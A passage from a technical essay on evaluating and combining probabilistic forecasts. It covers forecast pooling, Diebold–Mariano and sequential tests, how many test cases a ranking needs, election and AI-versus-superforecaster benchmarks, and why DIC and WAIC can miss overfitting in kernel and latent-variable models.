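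Vasnev and Pauwels (2013), in *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination*, found the same problem when forecasting whether the Federal Reserve would cut, hold or raise its target rate at each of 67 meetings between May 2002 and April 2010. Each of their four models used one predictor: money supply, unemployment claims, consumer confidence or manufacturers' new orders.

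| Forecast | Average log score per meeting |
|---|---|
| Weights inversely proportional to the size of each model's average log score | −0.83 |
| Equal weights | −0.86 |
| Optimal pool | −0.88 |
| Best single model (new orders) | −0.93 |
| One model with all four predictors | −1.40 |

For the first 41 meetings, the optimal pool put all its weight on the unemployment-claims model. Over the full period, that model's average log score was −1.10, the same as giving each of the three decisions a probability of one third. Every combination beat every individual model, even the best one, which nobody could have identified in advance. Equal weights beat the optimal pool by only about 1.3 nats in total, so 67 meetings are too few to rank those two schemes confidently.

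In the simulations for this example, the optimal pool of two closely matched models used only one of them about 70 per cent of the time, even after 36 forecasts. This may be correct, because the simulation gives one model an average relative advantage of exactly zero over the other, and since the logarithm curves downwards, the best long-run pool then leaves that model out. A more informative simulation alternates between two processes every five periods, with one model correct for each, so both belong in the pool. After 24 forecasts, the optimal pool still excluded one of them about 10 per cent of the time. Vasnev and Pauwels recommend using at least 36 forecasts to estimate the weights, in addition to the data used to fit the models.

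Stacking also has problems with small data sets. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and found leave-one-out estimates poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Vassend combined six machine-learning models on 12 data sets. On the smallest, with 65 cases, Akaike-style weights scored better than stacking, at −0.272 per case against −0.287. On the largest, with 30,161 cases, stacking scored better, at −0.321 against −0.345. Vassend's own method maximises the pool's log score on the fitting data minus a penalty for moving away from weights that favour the less optimistic models. It had the best score on nine of the 12 data sets, including the smallest. Vassend didn't test equal weights, so we can't tell whether any of these methods would have beaten them.

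A tie between equal and estimated weights does not prove that equal weights are as good. In a simulation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023), the best weight on one of two models was 0.25. At every sample size below 1,000, a standard test detected less than half the time that a weight of one half was worse. Frazier and colleagues conclude that the puzzle partly reflects weak tests, and that estimating the weights together with the models' parameters, instead of afterwards, removes it. Joint estimation suits long records better than short ones. When Yao and colleagues fitted joint mixtures to between 4 and 50 observations, stacking, which estimates the weights afterwards, forecast better in every case.

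Estimated weights can outperform fixed ones when there is enough data per weight. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) combines point forecasts of intensive-care measurements, with separate weights for each variable. The fitted weights cut the error by 8.67 per cent, against 7.89 per cent for the best fixed rule. For short records, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls the assumption that all the forecasts are equally good "arguably a plausible default". The paper proves that equal weights are the best choice under this assumption and some further conditions, for a family of scores that includes the CRPS.

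*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compares three models and two weighted averages of them on seven-day forecasts for Italy, issued daily from 2005 to 2020. On a score equivalent to the Poisson log score, with the sign changed so that higher is better, the single models scored −2.71, −2.80 and −3.02. One average scored −2.69 and the other, which Italy's operational forecasting system uses, scored −2.73. Both averages scored close to the best model and well above the weakest, so averaging can protect a forecaster who cannot reliably rank the models from choosing a poor one.

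### If none of the models is right

Pooling models doesn't identify which one is right, so a scientist can't learn from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 whether earthquakes cluster in a particular way. The weights in Bayesian model averaging are the probabilities that each model is true, but only if we assume that one of the candidates is true.

Geweke and Amisano reply that, at least in the social sciences, there is no reason to believe any candidate is true, and that forecasters don't need a true model. If one of the models were the true process, the optimal pool would give it all the weight in the long run, so a long record on which several models keep substantial weight is evidence that none of them is true. With 20 or 40 outcomes, the weights are too noisy to support that conclusion.

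Pooling also doesn't remove the need for better models. In another of their examples, each outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the previous outcome was positive or −1 if it was negative. Two models treat the outcomes as independent draws from a single normal distribution, one with a mean of at least 1 and the other with a mean of at most −1. Each scores −1.97 per outcome on average, and an equal pool of the two scores −1.87. The true process scores −1.42 because it uses the previous outcome, which neither model uses and no weighting of them can recover.

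## How many test cases a ranking needs

A forecaster who knows which of two models is better has less reason to pool them. Whether a test set can show which is better depends on its size and on the mean, d, and standard deviation, s, of the case-by-case differences between the models' scores.

### Lead and noise

Over n independent test cases, the better forecast has an expected lead of nd nats, and the standard deviation of that lead is s√n. The ratio of the two, √n × d/s, grows only with the square root of n.

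By the usual convention, a lead is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant lead, the better forecast therefore needs an expected lead of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting √n × d/s to 2.8 gives

n = (2.8 s/d)².

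Suppose the outcomes are standard normal, one forecast is exactly right, and the other differs only in having a mean of 0.2. The score difference on an outcome y is 0.02 − 0.2y, so d is 0.02, s is 0.2 and n is 784. Forecasts A and B differ more, so the formula gives only 22 cases if A is right and 54 if B is right.

With the shifted mean, a test set of a given size produces these results:

| Test cases | Worse forecast leads | Better forecast leads significantly | Worse forecast leads significantly |
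|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 24% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 16% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 270 | 5% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 784 | 0.3% | 80% | under 0.1% |

With 20 cases, as in the smaller of the two earthquake test sets mentioned at the start, the worse forecast comes out ahead about one time in three. Significant results are rare, and they overstate the difference between the forecasts, because significance requires a lead of at least 1.75 nats and the expected lead is 0.4.

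About 270 cases are enough to put the better forecast ahead 95 per cent of the time, but showing that its lead is statistically significant usually takes more. With fewer than about 46 cases, pooling the forecasts equally is better than choosing the leader. After 20 cases, choosing the leader loses an average of 0.0065 nats per later outcome, compared with 0.005 for an equal pool.

When one forecast is right and the other is close to it, s² is roughly 2d and the formula simplifies to n = 15.7/d, so the test set has to be large enough for the expected total lead to reach about 16 nats. A forecaster can use this to plan a test before any outcomes arrive, by deciding the smallest difference that would matter. An advantage of 0.02 nats per outcome means about 2 per cent more density on a typical outcome, which few people would need to detect unless they issue thousands of forecasts.

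### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, tests the null hypothesis that two forecasts have the same expected score. It divides the average score difference by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. For one-step forecasts, the original version uses the ordinary standard error, s/√n. On the five invented outcomes, A's lead of 0.58 nats with a standard error of 2.00 gives a statistic of 0.29, well below the two-sided 5% threshold of 1.96.

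The test works with any score. Diebold stresses that its only assumption is that the score differences have a constant mean and variance over time, and that the covariance between two of them depends only on how far apart they are. A crisis that worsens both forecasts' scores equally does not affect the differences. Diebold recommends plotting the differences to check for trends and breaks. That is good advice, although in a series of 20 a break would have to be large to show up.

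The differences don't have to be independent, but the standard error has to allow for any correlation between them. If γ₀ is their variance and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart, the variance of the average over a long series is about

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / n.

The sum in brackets is the long-run variance. For forecasts h steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano suggested including covariances up to h − 1 steps. One-year-ahead forecasts made in January and April both miss a shock that arrives in summer, so their errors are correlated. If the forecasts make the best use of the available information, their errors are uncorrelated once the forecast periods no longer overlap.

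Real forecasts often fall short of that ideal, and their errors stay correlated for longer. A short series also gives poor estimates of the covariances. The estimated long-run variance can be negative, and the test then has no standard error. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples* that this happens frequently with forecasts several steps ahead.

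### Repairs for small samples

In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed two corrections. They multiply the statistic by

√( (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n ),

and compare the result with a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose tails are fatter than the normal's. With 20 one-step forecasts, the original statistic then has to exceed 2.15 instead of 1.96. With 20 forecasts four steps ahead, it has to exceed 2.54.

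These corrections don't help with correlation that lasts longer than h − 1 steps. For example, Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, used squared errors to compare two forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. One came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other assumed no change. The survey's estimates were more accurate, with a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 2.83, which would occur about once in 200 tests of equally good forecasts.

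However, the differences had a correlation of 0.665 one quarter apart and 0.298 two quarters apart. Once the standard error included these correlations, the statistic fell to 1.81. The variance of the average was 2.4 times what the ordinary formula gave, so the 40 quarters carried about as much information as 16 independent ones.

The threshold has to change too. The usual theory treats the long-run variance as known, but an estimate from 40 correlated numbers is very noisy. Fixed-smoothing asymptotics derives the distribution of the statistic without assuming that this noise vanishes. One version, fixed-b, keeps the number of covariances in the estimate at a constant fraction b of the sample size as the sample grows. In the unemployment example b is 0.15, which raises the 5 per cent threshold from 1.96 to 2.41. The other version, fixed-m, estimates the variance from m slow cycles in the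 data and uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With m = 3, the threshold is 2.45. The survey's advantage is not significant under either version, even at the 10 per cent level.

Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller propose a simpler alternative, which divides the test period into a few blocks, averages the score differences within each and applies an ordinary t-test to the block averages. With five blocks, the threshold for the t-statistic is 2.78.

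Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated these tests under both a true and a false null hypothesis. The simulated score differences stay correlated for much longer than h − 1 steps, which makes the setting hard for the original test. The detection rates below were measured after adjusting every test to a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 per cent.

| Test | False alarms, 75 cases, one step ahead | False alarms, 75 cases, 12 steps ahead | Detections, 75 cases, one step ahead | Detections, 1,000 cases, one step ahead |
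|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 5% | 16% | 9% | 75% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4% | 11% | 9% | 75% |
| Fixed-b | 4% | 5% | 13% | 81% |
| Five blocks | 6% | 5% | 12% | 57% |

Fixed-smoothing methods correct the false-alarm rate without losing power, which is a strong reason to use them by default. But with 75 cases, every test missed the real difference at least 87 per cent of the time, and a better threshold can't make up for having so little data.

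Results near the threshold also depend on how many covariances the analyst includes. For the survey's estimates of output growth over the same 40 quarters, Shin and Schor found that the fixed-b test was significant only at the three smallest settings they tried. They recommend plotting the result across the range of settings, which makes it harder to pick the one that gives the desired answer.

Another way to gain power is to test one part of the score. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) splits a score into calibration, which measures whether the forecasts match the outcomes on average, and discrimination, which measures how well they separate high outcomes from low ones. Professional forecasters of American inflation usually don't beat consumers significantly on the total score, but they are significantly better at discrimination. This is evidence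 about what professionals know, but the total score still determines which forecast to use.

### Significant results in the wrong direction

In the shifted-mean example with 20 cases, about one significant result in nine favours the worse forecast. The proportion can be much higher when the forecasts differ mainly on rare outcomes.

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated daily returns from a fat-tailed Student t distribution and compared the correct forecasts with forecasts from a normal distribution. Both predicted the cutoff return for the worst 1 per cent of days and the average return on those days. Over one trading year of 251 days, the Diebold–Mariano test significantly favoured the correct forecasts in 0.5 per cent of simulations and the wrong ones in 8.6 per cent. Over 2,500 days, it significantly favoured the correct forecasts in 36.1 per cent and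 the wrong ones in 0.1 per cent.

The normal forecast is less cautious, so it scores slightly better on any day without a large loss. It scores worse only on days with large losses, which occur two or three times a year on average. In a year with too few of these days, the wrong forecast ranks first. The score differences also look steady in such a year, so the standard error is too small and the wrong forecast's lead looks significant.

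Log scores have the same problem. In the earlier example where rare large values made B slightly better than A, most test sets of 20 outcomes contain none of those values. On those sets, A leads by an expected 6.4 nats with a standard error of about 2.4, so the test usually finds A significantly better. The small-sample corrections would not prevent this, because they estimate the variance from the same 20 outcomes. Before trusting a significant result, it helps to check whether the test period contained the kind of event on which the two forecasts disagree.

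### Testing while outcomes arrive

All these tests assume that the analyst fixes the number of cases in advance. Forecasters rarely do this, and instead check the scores every month and stop when one model seems clearly ahead. If two forecasts are equally good and an analyst tests them at the 5 per cent level at ten equally spaced times, the chance of finding a false difference at least once is about 19 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of tests grows without limit.

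Anytime-valid tests keep the false-alarm rate below 5 per cent however often the analyst checks the results. The simplest one uses the log score directly. Suppose forecast G is exactly right and a rival forecast F is ahead by L nats. Each new outcome y multiplies e^L by F's density at y divided by G's. Since the outcomes come from G, the average of that ratio is the area under F's density, which is 1. So e^L starts at 1 and keeps an expected value of 1.

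Suppose the analyst stops as soon as e^L reaches 20. The expected value of e^L at the stopping point is still at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, a result known as Ville's inequality. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, the analyst can reject the claim that G is right whenever F's lead reaches 3 nats, with at most a 5 per cent risk of rejecting it wrongly. If F is the exact forecast in the shifted-mean example, it reaches that lead after about 150 outcomes on average.

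That is far fewer than 784, but the null hypothesis is also much easier to reject. Here the null is that G is exactly right, whereas the Diebold–Mariano null is only that two forecasts, which may both be wrong, score equally well on average. If both forecasts are wrong and equally good, the gap between their cumulative log scores wanders at random and will eventually pass 3 nats in favor of one or the other.

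Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed a test for forecasts of yes-or-no events that doesn't require either forecast to be right. It works like a series of bets in which the analyst starts with one unit of capital and, before each outcome, stakes part of it on forecaster 1 beating forecaster 2. If the score difference lies between −1 and 1, staking half the capital multiplies it by 1 plus half the difference. If forecaster 1 is never better in expectation, no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average, so the capital has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. Rejecting the hypothesis that forecaster 1 is never better shows only that forecaster 1 was better on some occasions.

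In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas (2024) assess which of two forecasters is better on average. They compute a confidence interval for the average score difference so far and update it with each outcome. With 95 per cent probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value at that point. Their method allows the difference to change over time, which the Diebold–Mariano test does not, but each interval is wider than one computed once at a planned sample size. Their main results also require scores with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The log score has no lower limit and needs a separate treatment.

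### Where to cut a short series

Someone who splits a short series into fitting data and test data has to give up something on each side. The earlier example with the normal mean shows how much. One model fixes the mean at zero, and the other estimates it from the first m of 100 observations. The true mean is 0.3, so with all 100 observations the estimated mean forecasts better. Let b be the average of the first m observations and c the average of the rest. If the modeller fits once and scores plug-in forecasts on the rest, the second model's lead is

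(100 − m) × b × (c − b/2).

It wins exactly when c lies on the same side of zero as b and is more than half as large. The split gives the wrong ranking this often:

| Observations used for fitting | Observations used for testing | Wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 39% |
| 20 | 80 | 26% |
| 50 | 50 | 19% |
| 80 | 20 | 26% |
| 90 | 10 | 32% |

With 90 observations for fitting, the estimate is good, but errors arise because the test is too short. With 10, the test is long, but it compares forecasts based on 10 observations when the modeller wants to know about forecasts based on 100. A mean estimated from ten observations does forecast slightly worse than a mean fixed at zero, and the test often detects this correctly. Fitting on few observations hurts a flexible model more, because estimating k parameters from m observations adds about k/(2m) nats to its expected loss per outcome.

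Refitting the models after each test outcome removes much of the extra ranking error caused by splitting the data early. With an initial fit to 20 observations, one-step forecasts with refitting give the wrong ranking 14 per cent of the time instead of 26 per cent. AIC on all 100 observations gives the wrong ranking only 6 per cent of the time, in a setting where its assumptions hold.

Choosing the cut after seeing the results also makes a false positive more likely. If two fixed forecasts are equally good over 100 outcomes and an analyst tests them on the last 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the chance that at least one test finds a difference significant at the 5 per cent level is about 14 per cent, the same as when testing a growing sample five times. Diebold points out that methods that correct for the choice of cut lose even more power. It is simpler to fix the cut before scoring anything. An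 analyst who has no good reason for a particular cut can try several and report all the results.

### The best of many models

A similar bias arises in ranking many models on one test set. Suppose ten models are equally good and their total scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The expected lead of the top-scoring model over the group average is then 1.54 standard errors. With two models the expected lead is 0.56 standard errors, and with 100 it is 2.5.

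The winning model's score can be expected to fall on new data, because luck with the test set is part of the reason it won. This bias, called the winner's curse, is smaller when the models make similar forecasts, since much of their luck is then shared and cancels in the comparison. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test cases and grows with the number of candidates, so it is worst when many models are compared on a small test set.

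Juho Piironen and Aki Vehtari (2017) examined the effect in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, using simulated and real data. They compared ways of choosing which variables to include in a regression or classification model, where the number of candidate models grows very quickly with the number of variables. When data were scarce, choosing the model with the best cross-validation score tended to select overfitted models, and the winning score greatly overstated how well the model would forecast. The best forecasts came from keeping all the variables in one large model or averaging over the candidates. When a smaller model was necessary, looking for one that reproduced the large model's forecasts worked better than searching for the highest score.

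They also recommend a second layer of cross-validation around the whole search. The modeller leaves out part of the data, repeats the entire selection on the rest, and scores the selected model on the part left out. This gives a fair estimate of how well the selection procedure forecasts, but doesn't improve the selection itself.

Analysts can report an uncertain ranking without naming a winner by using Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason's model confidence set. The analyst tests whether all the models are equally good, removes the worst if the test rejects this, and repeats the test on the remaining models until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the final set contains the best model with at least the chosen probability. With few test cases, the set may include nearly every model, which is often the right conclusion even though it is uninformative.

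### American presidential elections

A test set of presidential elections grows slowly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) ask how many elections a better forecaster would need for a 95 per cent chance of holding the better record. They assume that elections are independent and that each forecaster's skill never changes, so their answers are optimistic.

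A forecaster who calls 75 per cent of winners correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead of someone who tosses a coin. One who calls 55 per cent correctly would need 559. Distinguishing two good forecasters takes longer still. Suppose the favourite wins 89 per cent of elections, and one forecaster always states 89 per cent while another always states 85. The first has the better Brier score whenever the favourite has won more than 87 per cent of the elections so far. The standard error of that share is 0.313/√n, so after about 660 elections the true share of 89 per cent is 1.645 standard errors above 87 per cent, and the first forecaster has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead. The paper's exact calculation gives 647 elections, or 2,588 years. An 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference would take about 1,900 elections.

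The results in individual states seem to offer 51 test cases per election instead of one, counting the District of Columbia. But a polling error in one state usually appears in others too. If the correctness of any two state forecasts has correlation ρ, N states are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.3, the 51 results are worth 3.2 cases. Adding counties or precincts could never raise this above 1/ρ, or 3.3, and would probably raise the correlation.

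To allow for these correlations, Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from the 2020 model of FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecasts elections from polls, and treated that model as the truth. They would need 21 elections, or 84 years, to reliably separate it from *The Economist*'s forecast from that year using Brier scores on the states. More than 1,000 elections would not be enough using the absolute error in electoral college votes. They also warn that a forecaster can do better on the average state but worse on the national result, because a few close states decide the election.

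The actual record is much shorter. Over the four elections from 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the two-party vote share by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and forecasts based on economic conditions and the incumbent's record missed it by 1.0. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in the first two elections and less accurate in the last two.

Vote shares give more information than winners about which forecast is better, but a ranking based on them still needs many elections. Suppose two forecasts of the national share are both normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, but one is right and the other is centred 1 point away. This is the shifted-mean example with a shift of half a standard deviation, and it takes 43 elections for the right forecast to be ahead 95 per cent of the time. That is 172 years instead of thousands, so choosing between serious forecasters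 still depends on judgements about their methods.

### Language models and superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), has many more test cases than elections do. *The copier line* counts 423,396 resolved forecasts on questions from prediction markets across 572 entries, or about 740 per entry. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries, with a p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The 95 per cent intervals of many entries overlap substantially, and the institute concludes that the results fit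 parity better than a lead for either side. The comparison is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the latest models answered different questions, so the ranking relies on an adjustment for difficulty instead of paired differences. Early leads have proved unstable. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that four DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking in March 2026, and that three of them had dropped below by April as more questions resolved. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on that ranking. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and AI systems answer the same questions, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of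 the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points and statistically significant.

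## Why DIC can miss an overfitted flexible component

A held-out score from only 20 or 46 earthquakes is weak evidence, and DIC has the advantage of using the whole record. But this helps little if DIC's penalty is badly wrong. The penalty is least reliable for a nonparametric component, whose shape comes from the data and can become more complex as data accumulate. A typical example is a map of where earthquakes tend to occur. A map detailed enough to follow every past earthquake needs a heavy penalty, but DIC's may be light or zero, depending on how the modeller builds and fits the map.

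### Kernel estimates and Dirichlet process mixtures

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps. The usual bump is a normal density, and its standard deviation is called the bandwidth, h. For n points x₁, …, xₙ, the estimate at a place x is

f(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ),

where K is the bump. On a map, the height of the bump at its centre is 1/(2πh²). A wide bandwidth smooths the points into one broad hill, and a narrow one leaves a separate spike on each.

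The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model treats each earthquake as either a background event or one triggered by an earlier earthquake. Seismologists use kernel estimates in this model to describe where background events occur. In the classical version that *GP-ETAS* (2020) uses as a benchmark, each earthquake has its own bandwidth, which depends on the 15 nearest neighbours and is never below 0.05 degrees (about 5.6 km from north to south).

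A Dirichlet process mixture also adds up bumps, but it usually needs far fewer of them because many observations share one. Jensen and Maheu (2012), in *Estimating a Semiparametric Asymmetric Stochastic Volatility Model with a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, describe the prior as a process that assigns observations to clusters one at a time. The first observation starts a cluster. Observation t then joins an existing cluster of m members with probability m/(α + t − 1), or starts a new one with probability α/(α + t − 1). Large clusters therefore tend to grow, and the precision parameter α controls how often new ones appear. With α = 0.25, the mean of Jensen and Maheu's prior for α, the expected number of clusters is 2.0 for 40 observations and 3.3 for 7,319.

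The same prior can be written in terms of the clusters' weights. The first cluster takes a random fraction of the total weight, the second takes a random fraction of what is left, and so on indefinitely. With α = 0.25, the first three take 80, 16 and 3 per cent of the total on average. The data then change these weights, because an observation that no existing cluster explains well is more likely to start a new one.

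Most earlier studies of the ETAS model used point estimates of the parameters. Kolev and Ross instead fitted the whole model by Bayesian methods, with a Dirichlet process mixture for the locations of background earthquakes. The mixture's clusters are part of the posterior, so the forecasts include the uncertainty about the shape of the background distribution.

### How a kernel estimate scores its own data

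A kernel estimate centres a bump on each data point, which raises its score on the data used to fit it. On a map, the point's own bump adds 1/(2πh²n) to the density there, so halving the bandwidth h quadruples this contribution. If the other bumps contribute nothing at that point, its log score rises by log 4, or 1.39 nats, and the deviance falls by 2.77. The gain is smaller for a point with close neighbours, because their bumps also become narrower and reach it less. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, the total score on the fitting data rises without limit.

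Suppose a catalogue has four earthquakes at the corners of a square with sides of 20 km, and four later ones occur at the midpoints of the sides. The model has a kernel estimate for the locations and one ordinary parameter, the expected number of earthquakes in the period, with a vague prior. These are the results for four bandwidths, with log scores for the locations in nats (densities are per 100 square kilometres):

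| Bandwidth | Score on the four fitted earthquakes | DIC | Score with each left out in turn | Score on the four later earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | −14.6 | 28.3 | −15.5 | −14.3 |
| 10 km | −11.9 | 22.8 | −16.7 | −11.6 |
| 5 km | −7.3 | 13.7 | −35.4 | −12.6 |
| 2.5 km | −1.8 | 2.6 | −125.9 | −31.0 |

DIC is lowest at a bandwidth of 2.5 km, where the forecasts of the later earthquakes are worst. The score on those earthquakes is 19.4 nats lower than at 10 km. DIC falls by 11.1 from 5 km to 2.5 km, the full 2.77 for each of the four points.

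DIC's penalty doesn't offset any of this gain. The modeller computed the kernel estimate first and then held it fixed, so the estimate adds the same amount to the average deviance as to the deviance at the posterior mean. It therefore cancels out of the effective number of parameters, p_D, which is the difference between the two. Only the expected number of earthquakes varies between posterior draws, and p_D is 1.04 at every bandwidth. Millar (2014), in *Beyond DIC*, reports that several statisticians consider DIC's penalty too small in general and recommend adding p_D a second time. Doing so doesn't help here, because the kernel estimate contributes nothing to p_D.

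WAIC has the same fault, because the kernel estimate's part of each log density is the same in every draw and so adds nothing to the penalty. The reweighting shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation fails for a similar reason. It gives more weight to draws that depend less on the left-out earthquake, but every draw uses the same map, which still includes that earthquake's bump. Refitting only the ordinary parameter without the earthquake doesn't remove the bump either.

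The modeller therefore has to rebuild the kernel estimate in every fold, as in the fourth column of the table. For leave-one-out, this takes almost no extra work. If a point's own bump supplies a share p of the density there, the density without that point is

f(x) × (1 − p) × n/(n − 1).

At a bandwidth of 10 km, p is 0.78 for each corner of the square. At 2.5 km it is almost 1, so removing a corner's own bump leaves almost no density there. The leave-one-out scores rule out the two narrow bandwidths, but they favour 20 km over 10 km, even though 10 km was better for the later earthquakes. With one corner left out, the nearest remaining earthquake is 20 km away, while the later earthquakes were only 10 km from their nearest neighbours. Four points are too few for a precise choice of bandwidth.

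In each fold, the modeller also has to recompute any other quantity that is computed from the data and then held fixed. This includes the nearest-neighbour bandwidths, since the missing earthquake may have been one of the 15 neighbours.

The neighbour rule limits the overfitting. If earthquakes are spread evenly around a point and the bandwidth equals the distance to the fifteenth neighbour, the point's own bump supplies about 3 per cent of the density there. In a catalogue of 1,000 such earthquakes, the score on the fitting data would still be about 32 nats higher than the leave-one-out score, which lowers DIC by 64. A difference of that size is enough to decide most comparisons with a model whose flexible part adds to the penalty.

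A milder version of the problem occurs with Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions. A few covariance parameters control the smoothness. *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (Vanhatalo, Riihimäki and colleagues, 2012) describes software that can hold these parameters at their most probable values and average only over the function. DIC's penalty then accounts for the function's flexibility at that smoothness, but not for fitting the smoothness itself. The toolbox's k-fold cross-validation repeats the inference for every fold, including the fitting of these parameters.

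### Hidden variables that absorb noise

DIC may not penalize a flexible component enough, even when the component is estimated as part of the posterior. Many flexible models include latent variables, which are hidden quantities attached to single observations or to groups of them. Examples include the daily volatilities in a stochastic volatility model and the labels that assign observations to clusters in a mixture model.

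There are several ways to calculate DIC for a model with hidden variables. The conditional DIC treats the hidden values as parameters and uses the probability of the data given those values. The observed-data DIC first averages over the possible hidden values, leaving only the ordinary parameters. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018) point out in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* that model code for the widely used programs BUGS, JAGS and Stan normally specifies the conditional version. Researchers can therefore end up using it to compare models without having chosen it.

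A simple case shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 observations come from a standard normal distribution. One model uses that distribution directly. Another treats each observation as the sum of a hidden value with variance r and noise with variance 1 − r, where both are independent zero-mean normals and r is a known number between 0 and 1. The sum is also standard normal, so the two models give every data set the same density, make identical forecasts of new observations, and have the same observed-data DIC.

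Given an observation y, the hidden value has a posterior mean of ry and a variance of r(1 − r). The average conditional DIC per observation works out as

2.838 + r + log(1 − r).

The last two terms add up to a negative number whenever r is above zero, and their sum falls without limit as r approaches 1. These are the average results for the 100 observations:

| Share of variance in the hidden values, r | p_D, conditional | Conditional DIC | Conditional WAIC | Observed-data DIC |
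|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 283.8 | 283.8 | 283.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 264.5 | 263.4 | 283.8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 143.5 | 122.0 | 283.8 |

The conditional DIC is 140 points lower with r = 0.9 than with r = 0, although only the way the modeller wrote the model has changed. The penalty now counts each hidden value as 0.9 of a parameter, but according to Plummer's formula for linear models, each should add 9. Adding p_D a second time would raise the DIC to 233.5, which is still 50 points too low.

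If the hidden values are real and permanent, the conditional DIC estimates how well the model would predict a second measurement of each of the same 100 units. But the data have only one measurement per unit, so they can't show whether a second would resemble the first. If the hidden values are only a way of representing the noise, the second measurement will be unrelated to the first, and a forecast centred on 0.9 times the first will do very badly.

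Exact leave-one-out cross-validation corrects the error in this example. When an observation is left out, only the prior informs its hidden value, so the forecast is the standard normal again and every value of r gets the same score. The reweighting shortcut is inaccurate at r = 0.9, but the problem is detectable because the diagnostic k is then about 0.9, above the usual limit of 0.7. WAIC is even further off than DIC. Vanhatalo and colleagues suggest comparing p_D with the number of observations and treat a relatively large p_D as a sign of possible overfitting. Here p_D is 90 for 100 observations, which is clearly large.

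With several observations per group, the modeller has to choose between two versions of WAIC, both legitimate. Merkle and colleagues show that the conditional WAIC corresponds to leaving out one observation at a time, and the version with the hidden variables averaged out corresponds to leaving out a whole group. In the earlier example of pupils in classes, the first tests forecasts for another pupil in a known class, and the second tests forecasts for pupils in a new class. Switching from DIC to WAIC therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the modeller also chooses the version that matches the forecasts of interest.

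### Evidence on conditional and observed-data DIC

In 2009, Russell Millar tested the conditional DIC on two models of counts. In both, each count follows a Poisson distribution with its own hidden rate, which comes from a gamma distribution in one model and a lognormal distribution in the other. Chan and Grant (2014), in *Fast Computation of the Deviance Information Criterion for Latent Variable Models*, report that the conditional DIC almost always preferred the gamma model, even when Millar had simulated the data from the lognormal one. Millar called DIC "a potentially dangerous tool in the present context". The observed-data DIC performed well.

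The conditional DIC fails partly because, given the rates, both models are the same Poisson model. It can distinguish them only by how closely each prior lets the rates follow the individual counts, which is a poor guide to which distribution the rates came from.

More data don't necessarily help, because a model with one hidden value per observation gains a parameter with each new observation. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, cite a 2020 result by Yong Li, Tao Zeng and Jun Yu that, for this reason, a conditional DIC is biased even in large samples. They also describe a 2024 simulation study of multilevel regressions in which the versions that average out the hidden variables outperformed the conditional ones.

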